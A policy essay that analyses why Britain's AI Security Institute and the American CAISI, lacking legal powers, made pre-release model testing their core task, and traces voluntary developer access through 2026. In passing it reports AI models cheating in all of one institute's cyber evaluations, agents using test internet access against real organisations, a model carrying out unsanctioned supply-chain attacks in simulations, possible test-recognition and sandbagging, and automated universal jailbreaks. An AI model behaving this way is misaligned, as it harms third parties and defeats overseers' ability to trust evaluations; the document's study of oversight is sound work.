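# Why new AI agencies without legal powers chose model testing: the institutional fit explanation

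## The new AI agencies and what their testing involves

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States are small government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Both date from 2023. Their staff give a model tasks and attack it to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, often before the developer (the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) releases it. No law requires developers to submit their models to either body, so the testing depends on developers agreeing to it.

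The institutional fit explanation is that governments chose model testing because it suited the means available to the new agencies. They could test with the companies' consent, the work attracted machine-learning researchers quickly, and it needed no legislation. Other explanations are that the developers steered governments towards testing, or that testing was simply the best method available. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how the two agencies were created, what their testers do with a model, and what the law does not let them do.

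### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The British body grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023 according to the OECD's policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). By the autumn it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also set out three functions, with evaluating advanced AI systems listed first, followed by doing basic safety research and helping governments, companies and researchers to exchange information.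 By February 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was reporting that pre-deployment testing had begun.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced this in February 2025, though the OECD entry dates it to January. The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. The renaming came with a wider brief on AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

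Its parent department has changed too. The institute sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the government split that department's functions among others. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, responsibility for the institute was to pass to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister. The move seems to have taken effect by the autumn, since the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In December, the footer of the institute's website still named the old department.

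### The American centre inside NIST

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST has traditionally developed measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice.

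In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre stayed inside NIST and testing continued. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Testing in Britain also survived changes of governing party and name, so any explanation of why testing lasted has to cover both countries.

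CAISI got its latest name because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department explained in *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change most likely happened within the following fortnight, since UK AISI was using the new name by 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). "CAISI" here means the American body under any of its three names.

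NIST lists the centre's current duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks, chiefly cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, checking for backdoors, among other things. Its brief is narrower than UK AISI's original one, which also covered effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, and the danger that people lose control of advanced systems.

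### One model through a pre-deployment test

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because both OpenAI and UK AISI have published material on it. Tests of other models help fill in the steps.

Before testing starts, the developer and the agency agree on what the testers will get and what they may do with it. In the United States, these agreements can change with the politics. When CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Testers often receive a slightly different version of the model from the one the public will use. It may be unfinished. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)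 described alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It may also have its safeguards switched off. AISI ran its cyber tests of Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, as it noted in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With safeguards on, a tester often cannot tell whether a model is unable to carry out an attack or is only refusing to, and an attacker who breaks the safeguards can use the model without them.

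Testers then set the model tasks. In cyber security, the simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are harder tasks, in which the model must attack a simulated computer network over many steps. The range that UK AISI used for Astra, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose designers had planned for attacks and put the design through a security review. It has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, but Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still solved it. UK AISI published these results on 1 December 2026, about three months after the date on Astra's safety documentation, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of what anyone knew before release.

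Scores from such tasks can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The testing can also be dangerous. AISI gives agents some of the tools a real attacker would have, including internet access, and in a small number of runs agents used that access against real people and organisations. After disclosing this in August 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and cleared most testing to resume.

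For biological and chemical risks, testers mainly want to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions concentrate on ambiguous cases, where the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Accuracy was generally around 50%, with the best models at roughly 67%, and models mostly answered even the questions that they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because models can learn a widely distributed test, and their scores then mean little. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether coding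 agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools may do less good.

Autonomy tests assess what a model could or would do without a person directing it. UK AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself unaided, and its SandboxEscapeBench (2026) tests whether a model can break out of the sealed software environment in which testers run an agent. UK AISI also evaluated Astra's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitorability (whether an overseer can tell what the model is doing). OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), has a section on each evaluation.

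OpenAI described Astra as a significant step forward and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both statements may be true, since they are based on different tests, but a reader with only OpenAI's summary would have missed the Institute's important finding.

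Testers also attack the safeguards, usually with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring requests to get a model to answer ones it should refuse. OpenAI has described rounds of internal and external jailbreak testing for Astra, followed by fixes and checks that earlier jailbreaks no longer worked. Government testers do similar work with several companies. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

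Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix the problems they reveal, and to officials, as a warning of what is coming. In its 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also planned to share results with regulators, foreign partners and the public where it could do so safely. The public usually sees a summary in the developer's system card, a post by the agency, or both. Sometimes the two governments test together, as they did in late 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1.

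The agencies also test some models that don't come to them this way. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released on 16 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers can in principle study a public model without its maker's help, but they need permission to test one before release, which is when the agencies' lack of power matters most.

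### What the agencies cannot do

Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". The institute relies on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

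Neither body can set binding conditions, fine a company or stop a release. The British government said from the start that its institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, when UK AISI set out the technical practices it wanted developers to follow, it added that it was not seeking to mandate them. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and standards, and its duties include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The White House's framework for testing frontier models, which officials finalised in August 2026 but had not published by the following month, is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If a test turns up something alarming, the agency can tell the developer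 and ministers.

Statutory powers are easy to confuse with statutory footing. Statutory powers are powers that a legislature gives a body over others. For example, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demand information from online platforms and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Statutory footing means only that a body's existence and duties are set out in law. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee and requires it to advise on carbon budgets and report to Parliament on progress, but gives it no power over any company.

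UK AISI began with neither a statutory basis nor legal powers. CAISI's parent, NIST, has a basis in law, since Congress founded its forerunner in 1901, but the executive branch created the centre itself. The lack of a statutory basis helps explain how a Commerce Secretary could re-establish the American body by announcement and a Prime Minister could move the British one in a wider reorganisation. A statute that only made UK AISI permanent would make such changes harder, but it would not require any developer to open a model to testers. The lack of legal powers therefore matters more to the institutional fit argument than the lack of a statutory basis.

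A lack of legal powers does not by itself explain why testing became the core task of the new AI agencies. A body that can only ask for cooperation could have paid for research, collected reports of harm from the public, convened experts or advised ministers, and the 2023 paper allowed for much of this. Yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that UK AISI's operating model still centres on getting access to models before release. CAISI also kept its testing role when a new administration remade it.

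## The institutional fit argument, premise by premise

The institutional fit argument has to explain why testing, out of the several tasks open to the agencies, became the main one. It has six premises:

1. The agencies were new, small and without powers over companies.
2. An agency can test models using access that developers grant voluntarily.
3. Testing attracts scarce technical staff quickly.
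4. Testing needs no legislation.
5. The other tasks open to the agencies met these conditions less well.
6. Governments adopted testing, and kept it, because of this match.

No published work seems to make the whole argument. Scattered remarks by researchers and officials come close to premises 1 to 4. The comparison in premise 5 and the causal claim in premise 6 are reconstructions, added here because the view depends on them.

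Premise 1 is the best documented. In February 2024, three months after its launch, UK AISI had two dozen researchers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). That October, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) reported in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that its American counterpart had around a dozen staff and $10 million. The British institute was less clearly small, since it had around £100 million. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and was one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The lack of powers has changed least. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body, noted it when the institute began testing, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, described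 the same limits two years later. Being new and small could therefore help explain why governments adopted testing in 2023, but only the lack of powers can still explain why it lasted.

Premises 2 and 4 overlap, because an agency that obtains models by agreement doesn't need a law to do so. Premise 4 is broader because it also covers money, staff and a place in government, which both governments provided without passing a law for the purpose. Premise 3 is about recruitment, since a machine-learning researcher who could work for a developer might join a government body to test frontier models but be less keen to join one that writes guidance.

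The argument depends heavily on premise 5. Funding research, convening experts and writing voluntary standards also need no statutory powers. If those tasks suited the agencies just as well, the lack of powers would explain why they did not license models, but not why they chose testing. The economist William Jackson argues more generally in *Functional Explanation in Economics* (2002) that showing an institution performs a useful function does not show that it was necessary, because a different one might have performed the function equally well.

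### How close published work comes

Araujo, Fort and Guest come closest. They study the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan, which they call the first wave of AI safety institutes, and find that all three are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes do research, work on standards and cooperate with other governments and companies. Evaluations connect these activities because researchers develop the tests, standards can build on them, and the results give officials in different countries a common language.

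Several remarks by Araujo and colleagues match the premises. They connect the institutes' technical focus with the goals of attracting top talent and moving quickly with little political friction. Their examples of recruits are Paul Christiano, who pioneered a method of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, who contributed to several areas of AI safety research. They also write that avoiding regulatory powers minimised political complexities. But they add that belonging to government probably helped the institutes negotiate voluntary access, because a company that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If so, voluntary access may still depend partly on powers that the government could acquire.

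However, they leave the question of why the institutes emerged outside their scope, and one of their remarks reverses the order of the institutional fit argument. They write that these bodies, apart from the EU's AI Office, stayed clear of regulation to protect their technical focus. In that account, governments wanted technical work and so kept powers away from the agency, whereas the institutional fit argument begins with an agency that lacks powers and ends with testing. The British dates give some support to the institutional fit order. The government's April 2023 announcement, which Araujo and colleagues cite, promised £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The taskforce and its funding came before the institute whose first listed function was evaluation.

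*Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, notes that most governments had chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI and that several had set up safety institutes instead. It adds that, half a year after the Bletchley summit, model evaluation had become the dominant approach. This is good evidence that the institutes filled a space that legislation might have filled, but it doesn't explain why they filled it with testing.

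Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, gives reasons for its success that resemble the premises. In *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Bradley credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. But Bradley was explaining why the institute did well, not why it chose model testing, and these advantages would have helped it at almost any task.

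### Why a match may not be a cause

Premises 1 to 5 could all be true and premise 6 false. Someone might take a job because a friend recommends it and only then discover that the office is five minutes from home. The short journey is a real benefit, but they would have taken the job without it. Ministers might likewise have chosen testing because developers recommended it, or because experts thought it the best way to learn what models can do, and only later noticed how easily they could staff it.

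In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology officially justified testing on its merits. It argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that governments could not make effective policy without understanding the technology better. It also argued that only governments could run tests on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. None of these reasons concerns convenience, but they do not rule out institutional fit, since a government has little reason to announce that it chose a task because it was easy. Premise 6 therefore needs evidence beyond these official reasons.

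A match between an agency's work and its means would also be likely whatever the cause. An agency whose work depended on powers, staff or laws that it could not get would probably have closed or changed its work by now, so the work of the surviving agencies will suit their means. Jackson describes the resulting temptation to think that an institution must have a function, or it would have withered away or never appeared.

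The social theorist Jon Elster made a stricter version of this objection against functional explanation, which explains a practice by the benefits it brings. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) quotes the five conditions Elster set in 1983. For a function to explain a practice, it must be an effect of the practice and must benefit some group. The people who carry on the practice must not intend the function, and the group must not recognise it, or at least must not see that the practice causes it. Finally, the function must maintain the practice through a causal loop that passes through the group. Elster thought most functional explanations fail this last condition because their proponents assume the loop without demonstrating it.

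For model testing, the group is the agency and the benefits are access, recruits and a public role that needs no statute. In one possible loop, the agency tests models, the results impress ministers and attract researchers, and the agency spends its larger budget on more testing. The argument needs evidence that this happened.

The two conditions about ignorance do not hold here. An early progress report from the AI Security Institute described the vision of "a startup inside the government", so its leaders were thinking about speed and organisation. By Elster's definition, institutional fit would then not be a functional explanation. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think Elster was wrong to include these conditions, because a practice rarely has benefits that nobody intends or notices. That seems right, but the explanation still needs a mechanism. If officials intended the benefits, their intention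 is the mechanism, and the evidence has to show that they had it when they chose model testing.

### Design, constraint and selection

"Testing suited the agencies" can mean that officials foresaw the fit (design), that nothing else was possible (constraint), or that the agencies tried several activities and testing was the one that grew (selection). Each reading involves a different mechanism and needs different evidence.

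If the match worked by design, officials compared the tasks available to them in 2023 and picked testing because it needed no powers and would draw researchers. The best evidence would be memos or testimony from that year recording the comparison. In *The Limits of Design*, the political scientist Paul Pierson accepts that an institution's effects may partly explain why it exists, but he finds such accounts plausible only where conditions were favourable at the design stage, or where the environment encouraged learning or competition. Conditions in 2023 were only moderately favourable to foresight. According to Araujo and colleagues, safety evaluation had begun to take off in industry and a few nonprofits in late 2022 and early 2023, so officials had about a year of other people's experience to draw on.

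The constraint explanation requires no foresight, since the options that needed legal powers would have dropped out on their own. The claim that nothing else was possible is false if taken literally, because the British institute's founding paper also gave it basic research and information exchange, and it went on to fund outside researchers. A looser version is more believable. The lack of powers ruled out licences, fines and inspection by right, and the agencies chose testing from what remained for some other reason, perhaps developers' lobbying or the quality of the method. This version can be true alongside either rival explanation, but it would not explain why the agencies chose testing over the other options still open to them.

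Selection would show up in budgets and staffing. In an account of its first year, the AI Security Institute described three lines of work: the science of assessing model safety, support for the wider research field, and global standards developed with governments and companies. Selection was operating if testing took a growing share of the money because it brought in models and recruits, while the other work did not grow. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe a similar case, in which the Young Men's Christian Association responded to changing pressures by opening its membership to people of all ages and religions, and its goals shifted from religious conversion towards character development through exercise and social activities.

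Selection does not explain well how testing began. It can explain why one activity outgrew others, but not why the agencies took up that activity in the first place. It also had little time to operate. Evaluation was already first on the British institute's list of functions in November 2023, and by the Ada Lovelace Institute's account it was dominant six months later. Selection may better explain why testing lasted through changes of government and name. Jackson describes a case of this kind, in which people do not intend a benefit at first but later recognise it and keep the practice because of it.

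The spread of testing to several countries is weaker evidence of institutional fit than it might appear. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all the first-wave institutes. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that organisations often adopt a form because it looks legitimate, whether or not it works well for them. Washington and Tokyo may have taken up testing partly because AI safety institutes were expected to do it. The adoption of testing by three governments would be much stronger evidence of fit if they had chosen it separately.

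### Fit with the agency and fit with the problem

In research on environmental policy, "fit" usually has a different meaning, which comes from the political scientist Oran Young. In *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems* (2002), Young writes about the match between an institution and the problem it is meant to solve. For example, an agreement to protect salmon or geese cannot succeed unless it includes every authority with jurisdiction along the migration route. Farrell and Thiel (2013), in *Nudging Evolution?*, cite Young's later and more general version, in which an arrangement works only if its design suits the particular problem. Fit in this sense is about what works, while in the argument about AI agencies it is about what an agency can manage with the means it has.

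Young describes an arrangement that suited its sponsors but not the problem it was meant to address. In the nineteenth century, leaders in the western territories of the United States wanted enough settlers to qualify for statehood, which would also create high offices for them to hold. They promoted systems of land ownership that brought in settlers but were wrong for the region, and defended them with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow", meaning that farming would bring rain.

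Model testing could likewise fit an agency's powers without being informative. If models could recognise a test and deliberately fail it, an agency could still hire people to build it and run it without legal powers or new legislation, but it would learn very little. Giving the agency powers would not help. In discussing proposals for a British law on frontier AI, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that compulsory evaluation is not sufficient if the system under evaluation can conceal its capabilities. Conversely, reading a developer's internal training records might reveal more than testing the finished model, but an agency that cannot demand the records cannot rely on that method.

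Judgements of fit also depend on whose purposes count. Farrell and Thiel insist that anyone who studies fit must specify "to what end" and "for whom". Testing might suit researchers who want interesting work, ministers who want to act without a bill, or companies that want to avoid binding rules. Only the first two belong to the institutional fit argument. If agencies adopted testing because it suited companies, and those companies worked to bring it about, the explanation is developer influence.

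### Three thought experiments

Testing could be convenient for agencies, welcome to developers and informative all at once, so evidence that it was any one of these does not show why agencies chose it. For example, the early growth of evaluation in industry and nonprofits could mean that companies supplied the idea, that experts had found a good method, or that a new agency could adopt something ready-made.

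The explanations do differ in the evidence they predict. If developers steered governments, the record should show that they proposed testing before officials took it up and backed it as an alternative to binding rules. If officials chose testing on its merits, the record should show that they compared methods by how much they reveal, and that bodies with very different legal powers made the same choice. If institutional fit was the cause, testing should be most prominent in bodies without legal powers and should weaken when access or recruits run short.

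Hypothetical cases make these differences clearer because they change one condition and keep the rest the same. We can consider what would happen to testing if the agency had full legal powers, if developers refused all access, or if testing were just as convenient but gave the agency no information.

| Imagined case | If institutional fit is the cause | If developer influence is the cause | If the merits of testing are the cause |
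|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can demand models, fine companies and stop releases | Testing loses its special advantage and competes with inspections, licences and fines | Testing stays central for as long as developers keep their influence, and the agency seldom uses its powers | Testing stays central and improves, because the agency can insist on better access |
| Developers refuse all access | The agency turns to work that needs no consent | Testing loses its main sponsors, and the refusal itself is evidence against this explanation | The government passes a law to compel access, or the agency tests models after release |
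| Testing is equally convenient but uninformative | Testing continues | Testing continues, perhaps with warmer support from developers | The agency drops testing once it finds out |

The nearest case to an agency with full powers is the EU's AI Office, which regulates the whole EU AI market. Araujo and colleagues report that evaluating general-purpose models is nonetheless one of its core activities. The law it applies also requires companies to provide technical documentation, report serious incidents and protect their systems against cyber attack. The example therefore partly supports both sides, because an agency with powers still tests models, but testing is one requirement among several. An agency that gains powers after years of hiring testers might keep testing out of habit, so a body that had powers from the beginning makes a cleaner comparison.

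Total refusal would do less damage than it first appears. It would end pre-deployment testing, but the AI Security Institute could still do some testing after release, since its first published technical results came from models that were already publicly available. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to leave the institute out of its pre-release testing is a smaller example of refusal, and there may be others that are not publicly known. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give access, so voluntary access has probably gone less smoothly than the record suggests.

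An uninformative test could survive for a long time. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use the term "phantom functions" for purposes that an object or ritual cannot fulfil, such as an amulet's power to ward off ghosts. People keep making amulets, even though some of them know that the amulets do not work. However, officials may sincerely believe in a bad test, and as long as they do, the merits explanation also predicts that testing will continue. The useful evidence is therefore what an agency does when it has reason to doubt its tests. UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. An agency that valued testing only for its convenience would have little reason to look for such a flaw, and less reason to publish it.

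## Voluntary access: testing without the power to demand it

Premise 2 of the institutional fit argument is that an agency can test models using access that developers grant voluntarily. Officials had good reason to expect this access in 2023, so the premise can help explain why governments took up testing. It can help explain why testing lasted only if developers kept granting access, and they have been less reliable than their early promises suggested.

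### Promises in 2023 and gaps in 2024

The first promises of access came before the institute existed. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reports that in June 2023 Sunak said Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. The taskforce that later became the institute was then about two months old. When officials put evaluation first among the institute's functions that November, they already had an offer of models to evaluate. The institutional fit argument depends on this order of events, but the order would be the same if the companies' offer had drawn the government towards testing.

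At the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Press reports of the speech listed eight companies that would deepen the access they already gave the taskforce: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Ada Lovelace Institute later listed only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published detailed terms, so it is hard to establish who promised what, and such a vague promise placed little burden on the companies.

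Within six months the voluntary arrangement looked weak. Politico reported in spring 2024 that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test by the British institute, and that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models they had not shared either. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given access. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the pre-release access the British institute requested. The companies' public objections were practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but thought it very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want companies to face separate demands in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

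Politico's account may have been too bleak. Companies keep information about unreleased models secret, and according to second-hand claims at the time, DeepMind was not the only developer sharing its models. Nobody seems to have confirmed those claims on the record, but if they were true, the institute had more access than it could disclose.

In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that it had evaluated 16 models. They also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. If Politico was right about OpenAI and Anthropic, they had changed their position since the spring. But the institute also regularly tested models that were already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the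 16 it had tested before release.

According to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), officials said companies cooperated because the institute was "world leading". Hersey also reported that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the promised legislation would make this easier. Voluntary access was evidently enough to start testing, but it did not bring in every developer the institute wanted. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by August 2026, according to CEPA.

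### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These were memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend and usually are not legally binding. They gave the agency access to major new models before and after public release (*OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, Communications of the ACM). The agency said they enabled "formal collaboration" on safety research, testing and evaluation (*OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, Silicon UK).

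Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign similar agreements until May 2026, 21 months later. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that these agreements also cover evaluation before release, assessment after it and other research. CAISI announced at the same time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. This figure can't be compared with the British one, because it counts evaluations and an agency may evaluate one model several times. The unreleased models are more useful evidence of voluntary access, since testers could only have got them from their developers. Voluntary access worked in the United States, at least with the companies that signed, and it kept working under an administration that came to office opposed to its predecessor's AI policy.

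Developers seem to have dealt with their home governments first. DeepMind was reportedly the only company to give the British institute early access in spring 2024, and its American agreement came two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American government within months of reportedly withholding early access from the British institute. Exceptions include Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, UK AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety in April 2026. If developers do favour their home governments, the British institute is in the weaker position, because most of the companies it depends on are American.

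### The interruption of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original model. UK AISI did not get the model before launch, although comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That conflicts with Politico's account of Claude 3. By 2026, however, unlike at the time of Claude 3, the institute was used to testing Anthropic's models.

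The British government played the episode down. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier, so Anthropic's refusal might have been one company's decision about one model. On 24 September, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

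A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British having tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) lists the models now at issue as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Unlike Mythos 5.1, these models were not restricted to a small group of approved users.

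The White House reversed itself in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing a Telegraph report from the day before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the newspaper reports of its start and end. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which launched nearly six weeks before the reversal. The reversal allowed developers to share their models with the institute again but did not require them to.

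This is the most damaging episode for premise 2 because, as far as is publicly known, the institute had done nothing to lose the companies' goodwill. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to expand access to more partners, domestic and international, as quickly as possible. An agency that depends on a company's consent also depends on anyone who can pressure that company. British officials feared that only Washington would get to review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any national AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

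### What access includes

How much access a developer grants matters, as well as whether it grants any. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, testers and governments adopt common names for the levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer would. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two.

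In 2024 the British institute was near the bottom of this scale. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, access usually meant prompting the model through an application programming interface, the channel other software uses, without seeing its training data. Testers could see how a model behaved but had trouble judging whether it had dangerous abilities that their prompts had missed. Goldman quotes Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security non-profit, whose group counted 23 security risks inside the black box that only the vendors manage.

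The terms of access have improved in at least one respect. The institute tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. But developers grant this kind of access case by case, and one such test does not show that the institute always gets it.

Which version the agency tests also matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that even small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features. A developer could let an agency test one version and sell another, which the Institute called a "bait-and-switch" dynamic. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer that keeps improving a model until launch will release something slightly different from what the testers saw.

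There is much less public information about how long testers get. The announcements of the American agreements promised access before release but gave no number of days. RUSI recommends that access be time-limited and follow the principle of least privilege, which means testers get only the access their task requires. Both rules protect the developer's secrets, but they also limit what testers can investigate when a result surprises them, so the length of access can matter as much as its depth.

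The institute also negotiates publication with developers. Ilott and Leung explained that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. But it has published findings that a developer would not have chosen to advertise, such as the unsanctioned attacks that Astra carried out in simulations. Developers therefore do not seem to have a veto over everything it publishes. It is less clear what would happen if a company objected strongly to a particular result before launch.

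RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to find problems such as jailbreaks. If so, an agency that gets the same access every year will learn less each time, and it will have to keep asking companies for more to learn as much as before.

Developers also choose which outsiders get access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) looked at six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that they control access and can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. Mozilla was studying independent researchers, who have less standing than a government agency, but UK AISI was in a fairly similar position in September 2026. On the day that Semafor reported Anthropic's refusal, Anthropic announced that it would give "wide-ranging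 access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

### Why a company would agree

A company that can legally refuse testing must get something from agreeing to it. The most direct benefit is free work by skilled testers, who can find flaws before release, when they are less harmful and less embarrassing to the company. According to CEPA, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before launch.

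Governments can also offer knowledge that companies cannot buy, which was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's case for testing in 2023. A developer can hire chemists and professional hackers, but it does not normally know what the intelligence services know about hostile states and terrorist groups. This knowledge gives a company a reason to go to a government agency rather than a private tester, and it is probably the agencies' best asset in bargaining for access.

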